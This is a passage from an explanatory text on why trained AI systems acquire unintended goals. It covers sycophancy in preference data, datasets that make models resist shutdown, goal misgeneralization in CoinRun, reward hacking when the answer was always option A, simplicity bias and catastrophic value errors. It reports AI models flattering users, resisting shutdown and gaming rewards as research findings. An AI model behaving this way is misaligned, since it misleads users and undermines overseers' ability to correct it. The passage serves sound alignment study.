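But agreeing with someone who is right is good behaviour, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The paper applied this to three collections of human ratings: HH-RLHF, from paid crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, from members of the public; and Community Alignment, from people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

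| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preferred and rejected responses were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally reward flattery, although the Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims are consistent with it. Even justified agreement could cause problems, because a reward model trained mostly on conversations in which the user is right may learn to reward agreement itself.

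Later training can turn a small preference into a large one. Leaving out ties, the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time. A reward model that captures only this would score agreeable responses 0.355 higher, by the formula for reward models given earlier. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for departing from the original language model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best trained model multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by

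e^(difference in reward / β)

If the original model agreed and disagreed equally often, the trained model would agree 59% of the time with β at 1, the same rate as the raters, and 97% of the time with β at 0.1. Real responses also differ in many other ways, some of which will favour disagreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's high-reward answers.

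Inappropriate agreement with users can also come from sources other than human raters. In a test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. They also trained a small model on scores from an automated judge. Instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down.

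An inspector reading a single comparison usually can't tell whether the rater liked the response's agreement with the user, its tone or its facts. A preference for agreement becomes visible only across thousands of comparisons, and only after someone has judged which users were right.

### How well readers can predict side effects

Ye and colleagues report that a dataset of business skills used to train Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 looked like ordinary training data but made the model more dishonest. To study such cases, they built an automated search for datasets that read normally but have unexpected effects. The search produced 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. Training on them causes behaviours such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset contained everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, but a model trained on it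 apologised repeatedly when criticised.

They then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each would cause. Most datasets caused several, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and a version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time. But 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have been right more often than the researchers. When only the behaviour each dataset was built to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 scored 57%, against 12.5% for chance. Ordinary data should be easier to judge, because the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess.

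Training a small model on the data may reveal more than reading it. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of those datasets had the same effect on a model about eight times larger. A developer would still have to test for the relevant behaviour, and some problems can fail to appear in a small model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, training on insecure code reliably corrupted the largest models but left most of the smaller ones unaffected.

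## Looking for other goals that fit the same data

Sometimes every label is right and the architecture can express the target, but the data also fit another goal. In the job screen, every past applicant had both qualifications or neither, so scoring applicants on just one of them also fitted the records.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on new examples from the training distribution. One of its illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.2 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.1 a day. It is also 0.1 if β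 is 0.6 and D is 2, so both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well. But about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic, and only about 1.5% at the peak of the second. The forecast a program gives may depend on where its search for β and D began.

Underspecification differs from inherited bias. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case even the best predictor for those data would have to use the ink. When a procedure is underspecified, a model that does what people want fits the data as well as models that don't. Under the convention adopted for the job screen, the harm from getting a worse model counts as part of the training gap, although different data could also prevent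 it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

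An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, so a raw success rate can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

"Going to the end of the level" could also mean either reaching the end wall or moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal was to move right. By contrast, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

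*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal but behaves as if it were pursuing a different one. The system need not represent a goal internally. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary failure of ability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties.

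In another example, the researchers showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The sample dialogues were all correct, but they fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "always ask something first".

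These cases support the paper's main claim that a correct specification isn't enough to give a system the intended goal. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed many of them to produce the failure. It can also be hard to tell whether the specification was correct. Shah and colleagues mention that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with a harmful one. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the labels would be at fault.

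A wrong goal can survive training even when some of the data distinguish it from the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider an agent whose total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the intended goal and its rival require different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues only the rival loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may return this one. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

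### Maths questions whose answer was always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced the same kind of failure in language models. They turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used 1,266 of them for training. In one version the correct option was always A, and in the other its position varied. They used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on each version, usually three times with different random seeds. The reward depended on choosing the correct option and using the right format, but not on the quality of the reasoning. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

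After training on the version where the answer was always A, Llama 3.1-8B went from choosing A on 26% of questions to choosing it on 94%, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. If A is correct for a quarter of the test questions, a model that chooses it 94% of the time can score at most 31%, with 25 points from the questions where A is right and 6 from the rest. You can therefore tell almost nothing from Llama's score about how much maths it could still do. The same is true of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%. Architectural position bias can't explain these results, because models with the same architecture generally showed no such preference after training on the shuffled version.

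The models' written reasoning was more informative. In one question, juice box A costs $4, box B costs $5 more than A, and box C costs $7 more than A. Asked how much more C costs than B, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that B costs $9 and C costs $11, a difference of $2, which was option D. It then chose option A, which was 3. Mishra and colleagues counted cases like this by looking for responses where the last number in the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong.

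| Right number but wrong option | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with the answer always A | After further training on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |

A second count, in which a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer, gave much higher figures, including 66% for Qwen2.5-3B. But the judge also reported such cases in 31% of the smallest Gemma model's answers after training on shuffled options, so some of what it counted had nothing to do with a preference for A, and the number check is safer evidence. The order of training may also have encouraged the split between reasoning and choice. In the first two of three stages, the models answered without reasoning or before it, so they could learn to choose A before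 their reasoning could affect the choice.

The preference for A sometimes spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology, logic and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Before the training, the rates were 4% and zero. Swapping the options shows that the model had learned to prefer a position, though an auditor who saw only the version with killing as option A might have concluded that it had acquired violent values. A user who relied on the model's answer could still come to harm.

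This was a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option. The larger Qwen models also kept high accuracy on the maths questions and seldom chose A without good reason. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than Qwen2.5-7B. How much a model could gain from the shortcut may also matter. A model that solves every problem earns the same reward as it would by always choosing A. One that solves two thirds of them can increase its reward by half if it always chooses A. For the weaker models, then, the wrong goal both fit the data and earned more reward than their existing ability did.

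Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled questions. Some returned almost to normal, but others recovered only partly. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects, at least as often as before the extra training. The model also still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A. With only 50 questions, a difference of a few points means little, but these rates are far above those of the models trained on shuffled options from the start. A developer who retested only the maths could declare a model repaired too early. The study used an extreme confound, and a weaker one might be easier to remove.

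### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

When several goals earn the same reward, the model's earlier tendencies can decide between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that mixes several fixed ways of behaving. Behaviour i has a share w_i of the mixture and earns an average reward r_i, and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Each share is proportional to e^(η_i), and training changes η_i at the rate

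w_i (r_i − R)

If two behaviours earn the same top reward, the one with the larger share grows faster, and its lead widens until the less rewarding behaviours have disappeared.

Their experiments show that this kind of selection can hide a failure outside the training data. They built a small language model that answered about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. Reward training on only the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the mark. The researchers built both behaviours into the model on purpose, so the result shows that reward training can have this effect, but not that it usually does.

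Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied goals that agents acquired without such help. Their agents learned to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Each object has both a colour and a shape, so the reward fits a preference for either. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in succession. They tested each agent in 276 new environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per environment.

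The agents' preferences were coherent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. For each agent, Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would prefer in the remaining pairs. In a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, leaving out near-ties.

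Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different objects and training set-ups, so an investigator can't assume that shape will matter more in another system.

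Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue things and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, but crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young predict such results by simulating how training changes a short list of hidden values, w. An object's features form a list φ, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the others, and a table of numbers S translates between the hidden values and the features. The value of the object to the agent is v = φ · Sw. The higher this value, the more likely the simulated agent is to go to the object instead of wandering until time runs out. Without distracting objects, training to completion raises v to a fixed level, 1/τ, by changing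 w to

w + (1/τ − v) Sᵀφ / |Sᵀφ|²

In the simplest case, the agent learns every feature equally fast and no feature affects another. The agent then divides whatever value the object still lacks equally between its colour and its shape. If all values start at zero and the fixed level is 2, the results are as follows.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
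| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when its training begins, because it is red. It needs only 1 more, and the cross shape gets half of that. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the training order gives the cross shape twice as much value.

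In the real method, S makes some features easier to learn than others. Brown and Young estimated S, τ and the starting value from the agents' choices, and used the same estimates for all 298 agents. The estimated strength of the cross was 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls.

The method picked the preferred object in 87.71% of comparisons, again leaving out near-ties. The figure was 79.03% when counting only the mazes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28% on the first measure, so an agent's history matters. A version that used both stages but ignored their order scored 87.10%, so order mattered much less on average than the table might suggest. The method also gave useful predictions for agents trained in two stages when Brown and Young had estimated its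 numbers only from agents trained in one stage.

All the agents had the same small network and learning algorithm, and the researchers trained only one agent for each set-up without distracting objects. The method also requires a list of features that might matter. The researchers had such a list for these mazes because they chose the colours and shapes themselves, but nobody has one for a language model.

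### Building cases that separate the features

An investigator who suspects that a model has learned another goal can start by listing the features that correlated with the right answer in training. For the maths questions, the list would include the option's letter, its length and whether its number already appears in the question. For the job screen, it would include the degree and the experience. People who know how the data was produced are likely to think of more features than people who see only the finished dataset.

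The next step is to build test cases in which these features lead to different answers, and to label them with the answers people want. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test. One compares the model's performance on different groups within an ordinary test set. Another changes the whole test set in a specific way, as Mishra and colleagues did by shuffling the options. The third changes one detail of a single example and compares the outputs, as they did with the two careers. The third kind best identifies which feature the model uses, because everything else stays the same.

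Changing one feature at a time can fail to show that a model relies on several. The job screen that gave half the weight to each qualification still gives 0.5 to an applicant who has only one, so a firm with a cut-off of 0.4 would still accept the applicant if either qualification were removed. A model might likewise choose option A when it is the longest and otherwise choose whatever its reasoning supports. Testing combinations of features therefore helps too, at least for the features that seem most likely to matter. Each result also needs a baseline, such as the CoinRun agent that got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

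Testing a single trained model is not enough, because another model trained on the same data may learn a different goal. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

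They found similar variation in social bias. They fine-tuned 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, starting from five pretraining runs that differed only in their seed. All the versions were about equally good at the task. For sentences about people in different professions, such as doctors, they measured how much higher each version's similarity score was with a sentence about a woman than with one about a man. The correlation between these differences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. A developer who tested several runs could have chosen a less stereotyped model with little or no loss of accuracy.

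If runs differ this much on a test, the training data don't determine the behaviour it measures. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the data do determine it. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin in run after run, although seeking the coin would have earned the same reward in training. All the runs shared an architecture and a learning algorithm, which evidently made moving right easier to learn. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator. If every run learns the same wrong goal, an investigator still needs to find out whether the data ruled out other goals or the architecture and learning algorithm favoured this one. They may even favour a simpler goal that fits the data slightly worse.

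### Features that nobody listed

These tests will usually miss a feature that isn't on the list, because the test cases leave it as it was in training. Suppose the correct maths answer had also been the longest option in every question. Shuffling the options changes their letters but not their lengths, so a model that always chose the longest would get every shuffled question right. The investigator would conclude that the model could do maths, and more questions of the same kind or more training runs would only make that conclusion look more secure.

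Many such features never vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. Its training data fitted both "book what Alice prefers" and "book a restaurant". During the pandemic she would prefer video calls, but the assistant might still try to persuade her to go to a restaurant. Before 2020, few people testing it would have thought to include a pandemic. Countless other conditions have also stayed constant so far, and nobody can test them all.

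One partial solution is to have a program search for the revealing cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training methods that look for levels where an agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best possible agent would. An agent that always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the search will tend to produce such levels even if nobody has thought of the corner as a rival goal. They prove that if the agent can see the whole level and training brings its worst regret to within ε of the lowest possible, its average regret is at most ε for any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted the wrong goal better than ordinary training did, though not in every case.

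Another approach, which Shah and colleagues discuss, is to keep several models that fit the training data and ask a person to decide whenever the models disagree. This can reveal a feature that nobody listed, but only if the models have learned different goals. If every model has learned to book restaurants, they will all agree. The regret search would also miss the problem unless its simulator could produce a pandemic and its reward reflected what Alice would want in one.

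## Checking whether training settled for a simpler solution

The CoinRun agent's goal earned as much reward in training as the intended one. Training can also produce a goal that fits the data slightly worse than the intended behaviour, because that goal is simpler. This adds to the training gap, since a solution with a lower loss exists but training doesn't reach it.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that this could be a general obstacle to alignment. Their argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can compute the same function.

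### How a worse fit can win

The theory describes Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a starting probability, then raises the probability of settings that predict the examples well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the settings around a simple but misaligned solution with those around a complex but aligned one. After n examples, each solution has a score of roughly

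n × loss + λ × ln n

where the loss is the average log loss per example and λ measures the solution's complexity. The lower score wins, and a difference of s between the scores means odds of e^s to 1.

Suppose the simple solution has 0.01 more loss per example and a complexity lower by 10. The learner selects it while 0.01n is less than 10 ln n, or until n / ln n reaches 1,000 at about 9,100 examples.

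| Examples | Simple solution's extra loss | Its saving on complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Simple, by 59 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85 | Simple, by 35 |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Complex, by 101 |

The switch is abrupt. At 8,500 examples the odds are about 240 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 10,000 they are about 2,700 to 1 for the complex one. The formula omits some smaller terms, but they may not matter much here. If they added 10 to the natural log of the odds for the simple solution, the switch would come at about 10,200 examples.

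The size of the loss gap matters more. If the solutions differ on one example in a hundred, and the simple one has an extra loss of 1 there, the gap is 0.01. The learner then switches to the more complex solution after about 9,100 examples, of which about 91 distinguish the two. If the solutions differ on only one example in a thousand, the gap is 0.001 and the learner switches after about 117,000 examples. If there is no gap, as in CoinRun, the learner never switches.

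### What the theory counts as simple

With n examples, a learner can hardly distinguish settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. The score therefore depends on the share of all settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the solution's. This share is roughly (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm, λ ln n, is the second term of the score. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the exact definition of λ as the rate at which the share shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller.

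In the job screen with a fixed at 0, only the sum b + c affects the loss if every past applicant had both qualifications or neither. The best settings then form a line, and the nearly best ones form a strip around it. Making the tolerance 100 times tighter makes the strip 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2. If the records include all four kinds of applicant, a single pair of values is best, and the nearly best settings form an ellipse around it. The same tightening makes the ellipse 10 times smaller in both directions, so its area falls by a factor of 100 and λ is 1.

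λ reflects how precisely the parameters have to be set, so a network with billions of parameters can have a low λ. A solution with a low λ may not be one that people find simple. Levine lists as an open problem whether, even in a small network for modular addition, the least complex solutions are the ones whose method researchers can read from the weights.

Watanabe proved the formula for Bayesian learning as the number of examples grows without limit, assuming that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and meets some technical conditions. He also proved that the learner's average excess loss on fresh examples is about λ/n. This explains why a preference for low complexity can help prediction, but only for examples from the training distribution. As Levine points out, the theory doesn't show that the selected solution does what people intended rather than using a shortcut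 that fails elsewhere.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Unlike a Bayesian learner, gradient descent never compares all the settings, and whether it prefers the same solutions is still an open question. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, reports some of the best evidence that it roughly does. Across a range of architectures and datasets, the probability that gradient descent ended at a particular function correlated closely with its Bayesian probability. The smaller differences that remained depended on the training settings. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) provides some theoretical support by deriving a pull towards less complex solutions when training adds random noise to each step.

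In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used a network small enough to calculate the complexity of several solutions exactly. The network compresses six numbers into two and rebuilds them, and its main solutions correspond to regular polygons. The pentagon has a complexity of 7 and the hexagon 8.5, but the hexagon has the lower loss. The theory predicted that a Bayesian learner would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and in simulations it switched between 600 and 700. Gradient descent also moved from simple solutions with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss, but Chen and colleagues never saw it switch from pentagon to hexagon, even with 1,000 examples. Gradient descent may therefore stay with a simple solution when a Bayesian learner would have switched to a more complex one.

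In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. Each of their training sequences followed one of M hidden linear rules. A transformer could memorise these rules, or it could use a general method that works for any linear rule but fits the training data slightly worse. With 16 to 128 rules, the transformers first approached the general method and later moved on to memorising, as the formula suggests. With 362 or more, they went to the general method and stayed there, whereas a Bayesian learner would eventually leave it. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether the transformers lacked capacity, needed more training or followed a different principle.

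*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to showing a misaligned goal. An agent had to find cheese on a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up and left at random. Next it learned to head straight for the corner region, passing through the cheese when it could. Only later did it learn to go directly to the cheese. Each time its behaviour changed, its shortfall in reward dropped sharply and its estimated complexity rose. A developer who stopped training during the middle stage would have ended up with an agent that had the wrong goal, even though the reward and the training data clearly favoured the right one.

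These results support the general pattern that training moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. They don't show that the formula can predict when a large network will switch, because training steps are not the same as examples and all three experiments used small systems. The experiments also share an author, Daniel Murfet, with the original argument, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

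### Whether a preference for simplicity helps alignment

Large networks can fit even random labels perfectly, so for any training set, a vast number of network settings fit the examples but get nearly everything else wrong. Yet trained networks usually do well on new examples from the same source, because training doesn't choose among these settings at random. The existence of many misaligned goals that fit the data is therefore only weak evidence that training will probably find one.

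Some people extend this to values. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that human feedback comes so close to encouraging human values that the simplest way to fit it is to adopt the intended behaviour. A pretrained language model may already have concepts such as honesty, so using them might add little complexity, while reproducing each of the raters' mistakes would add more. Carroll and colleagues' transformers are a modest precedent, because their simpler solution was the one that worked for new rules.

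The argument is convincing for scattered mistakes, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them, but much weaker for systematic ones. If raters regularly prefer confident answers, a model can lower its loss by adding the simple rule "sound confident", and the intended behaviour is then no longer the best fit.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the opposing case. Acting on human values may require many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A rule of thumb that matches them on most training examples could need far fewer effective parameters, so training might find it first and perhaps keep it. Compressing the finished network could make the problem worse. The agent that headed for the corner is direct evidence that an agent can learn such a rule first, though finding cheese is much simpler than acting well.

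Values also differ from abilities in how errors get corrected. If an engineer's assistant makes arithmetic errors, its bridge designs will fail in simulation, which helps to correct it. An assistant that flatters its users gets no comparable correction unless people notice and object. Evidence that simplicity helps networks acquire abilities may therefore not apply to values.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show how the same preference for simplicity can help or harm. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to encode each label given that rule. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour and a watermark were often correlated with the correct answer, but only the digit's shape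 determined it.

As an invented example, suppose the colour rule needs 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, the shape rule needs 500 and wastes 0.1, and a rule that also uses the watermarks needs 5,000 and wastes none. Up to 2,000 examples, the colour rule gives the shortest description, so favouring simplicity does harm. From 2,000 to 45,000, the shape rule gives the shortest description, and favouring simplicity protects this intended rule. Beyond 45,000, the watermark rule gives the shortest description, but it may fail on images with new watermarks. Marty and colleagues found that real networks changed features in the order their theory predicted.

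Both sides of the dispute accept that training favours simplicity. They disagree about whether the intended behaviour is simpler than its imitations, and nobody has measured this for human values in a large language model. The answer probably depends on what the model has already learned. Tice and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's choices in situations the stories didn't cover, which is consistent with the idea that pretraining can make good behaviour easier to adopt. But researchers are far from being able to calculate in advance which behaviour training will produce. Even for a one-dimensional version of the coin game, Levine lists as unsolved the problem of finding the probability that a two-layer network learns to move right instead of going to the coin.

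### When a small error lets a catastrophic goal through

A developer can learn little from a loss gap of 0.01 about how much harm the simpler solution could do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model in which people and an agent each give every state of the world a value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees only that the two disagree about at most a certain share of the states. The agent then pushes the world towards the states it values most. Its goal counts as catastrophic if, as the agent's power grows, pursuing that goal always brings the world's value to people down to the lowest possible level.

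If the number of states is finite and people consider none perfect, a single error in an agent's values is enough to make it seek the wrong state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, one for each of two trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last of these causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause it. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still have a catastrophic goal.

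Errors matter less when many states would satisfy people completely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 states are perfect and people give the rest at least two different values. A catastrophic goal must be wrong about at least 201 states, because it has to undervalue every perfect state and overvalue one of the worst. A guarantee of at most 20% disagreement would rule out every such goal, though the agent might still bring about a mediocre state. But when states vary continuously, no positive error rate is low enough, because a goal can match people's values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state.

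An agent can also value all the right things in the wrong proportions. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that, like its owners, values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may serve as many as possible and leave every customer unhappy. The wrong weighting is harmless only if the owners could accept every outcome in which neither quantity can rise without the other falling.

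These theorems prove that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to find them. Cross and colleagues call the goal with the spike unnatural and expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. A preference for simplicity should help against the spike, because the spike is an extra exception. It doesn't help in the restaurant example, because the wrong weights are no more complex than the right ones.

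The danger also depends on how hard the system optimises. A classifier that is wrong about one case in a million will rarely make a mistake, because it doesn't choose its inputs. An agent that searches for the state it rates highest will pick the one it has wrongly overrated. Cross and colleagues therefore suggest designs such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the best-rated options. If there are 20 switches and one combination of settings causes a crash but is overrated, an agent that picks from the top 1% of combinations would choose the crash about once in 10,500 times.

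### What to check

A developer can first compare the model's loss with the lowest loss known to be attainable. If 30% of applicants with identical details accept an offer, no model can have an average log loss below 0.611 for that group. A loss of 0.621 is 0.01 above that minimum, which is as large as the gap in the worked example, though it may look like ordinary noise in the labels. For most large models nobody knows the minimum, but if another model with the same architecture reaches a lower loss on the same data, that proves the first one could improve.

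Longer training may close the gap, but a flat loss curve doesn't prove that learning has finished. Levine describes an exact result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for networks made of linear layers. The strength a of a learned pattern grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a), where s is the pattern's full strength in the data. If a starts at 0.001, a pattern with s = 0.1 takes nearly seven times as long to become half learned as one with s = 1, and the loss can stay almost flat in the meantime. Saving copies of the model during training is worthwhile because Carroll and colleagues' transformers eventually moved away from the solution that worked best on new rules.

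More data should help too, particularly examples on which the simple and the intended solutions disagree. In the earlier calculation, raising the share of these examples from one in a thousand to one in a hundred reduced the total number of examples needed from 117,000 to 9,100. Adding more data of every kind is less efficient, and it can make the problem worse if the data contain something like the watermarks.

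Finally, the developer should measure errors on rare cases separately, because a low average loss can hide a complete failure on 1% of cases. If the system chooses among many options, people should also inspect the ones it rates highest, because random tests can easily miss a rare error. Suppose one of 1,048,576 railway settings causes a crash and the agent overvalues it. Testing 10,000 settings at random has only about a 1% chance of including that setting, while inspecting the agent's highest-rated settings would find it immediately.

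## Telling the causes apart by experiment

A job screen that ignores experience may have learned from recruiters who ignored it. It may instead have learned from accurate records in which every applicant had both experience and the qualification the screen relies on, or neither. The fault looks the same in both cases, and even people with training find it hard to guess the cause. Black and Stoyanovich, in *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, reprint a 2023 study of 37 students who had taken a machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, the students still struggled to suggest plausible sources of unfairness and matching remedies.

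Retraining provides better evidence. An engineer changes only one ingredient and compares the old and new models on a test set that careful reviewers have labelled.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What should happen if this cause is at work | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Relabel a sample and retrain on it | Errors fall | The reviewers may share the old bias |
| Missing groups | Replace some common examples with examples of the missing group | Errors fall mainly for that group | The new examples may also have better labels |
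| Architecture cannot express the target | Use a richer architecture | Errors fall, even on the training examples | A richer network can memorise wrong labels |
| Architecture makes the target hard to learn | Test the untrained network, then change the suspected part and retrain | The bias exists before training and shrinks when the part changes | Training can remove or reverse an early bias |
| Training stopped too soon | Train longer | Loss and errors both fall | With biased labels, longer training can add errors |
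| Data fit several goals | Repeat from other random starting points and test on cases that separate the goals | Runs agree on ordinary tests but differ on these cases | Every run may learn the same wrong goal |

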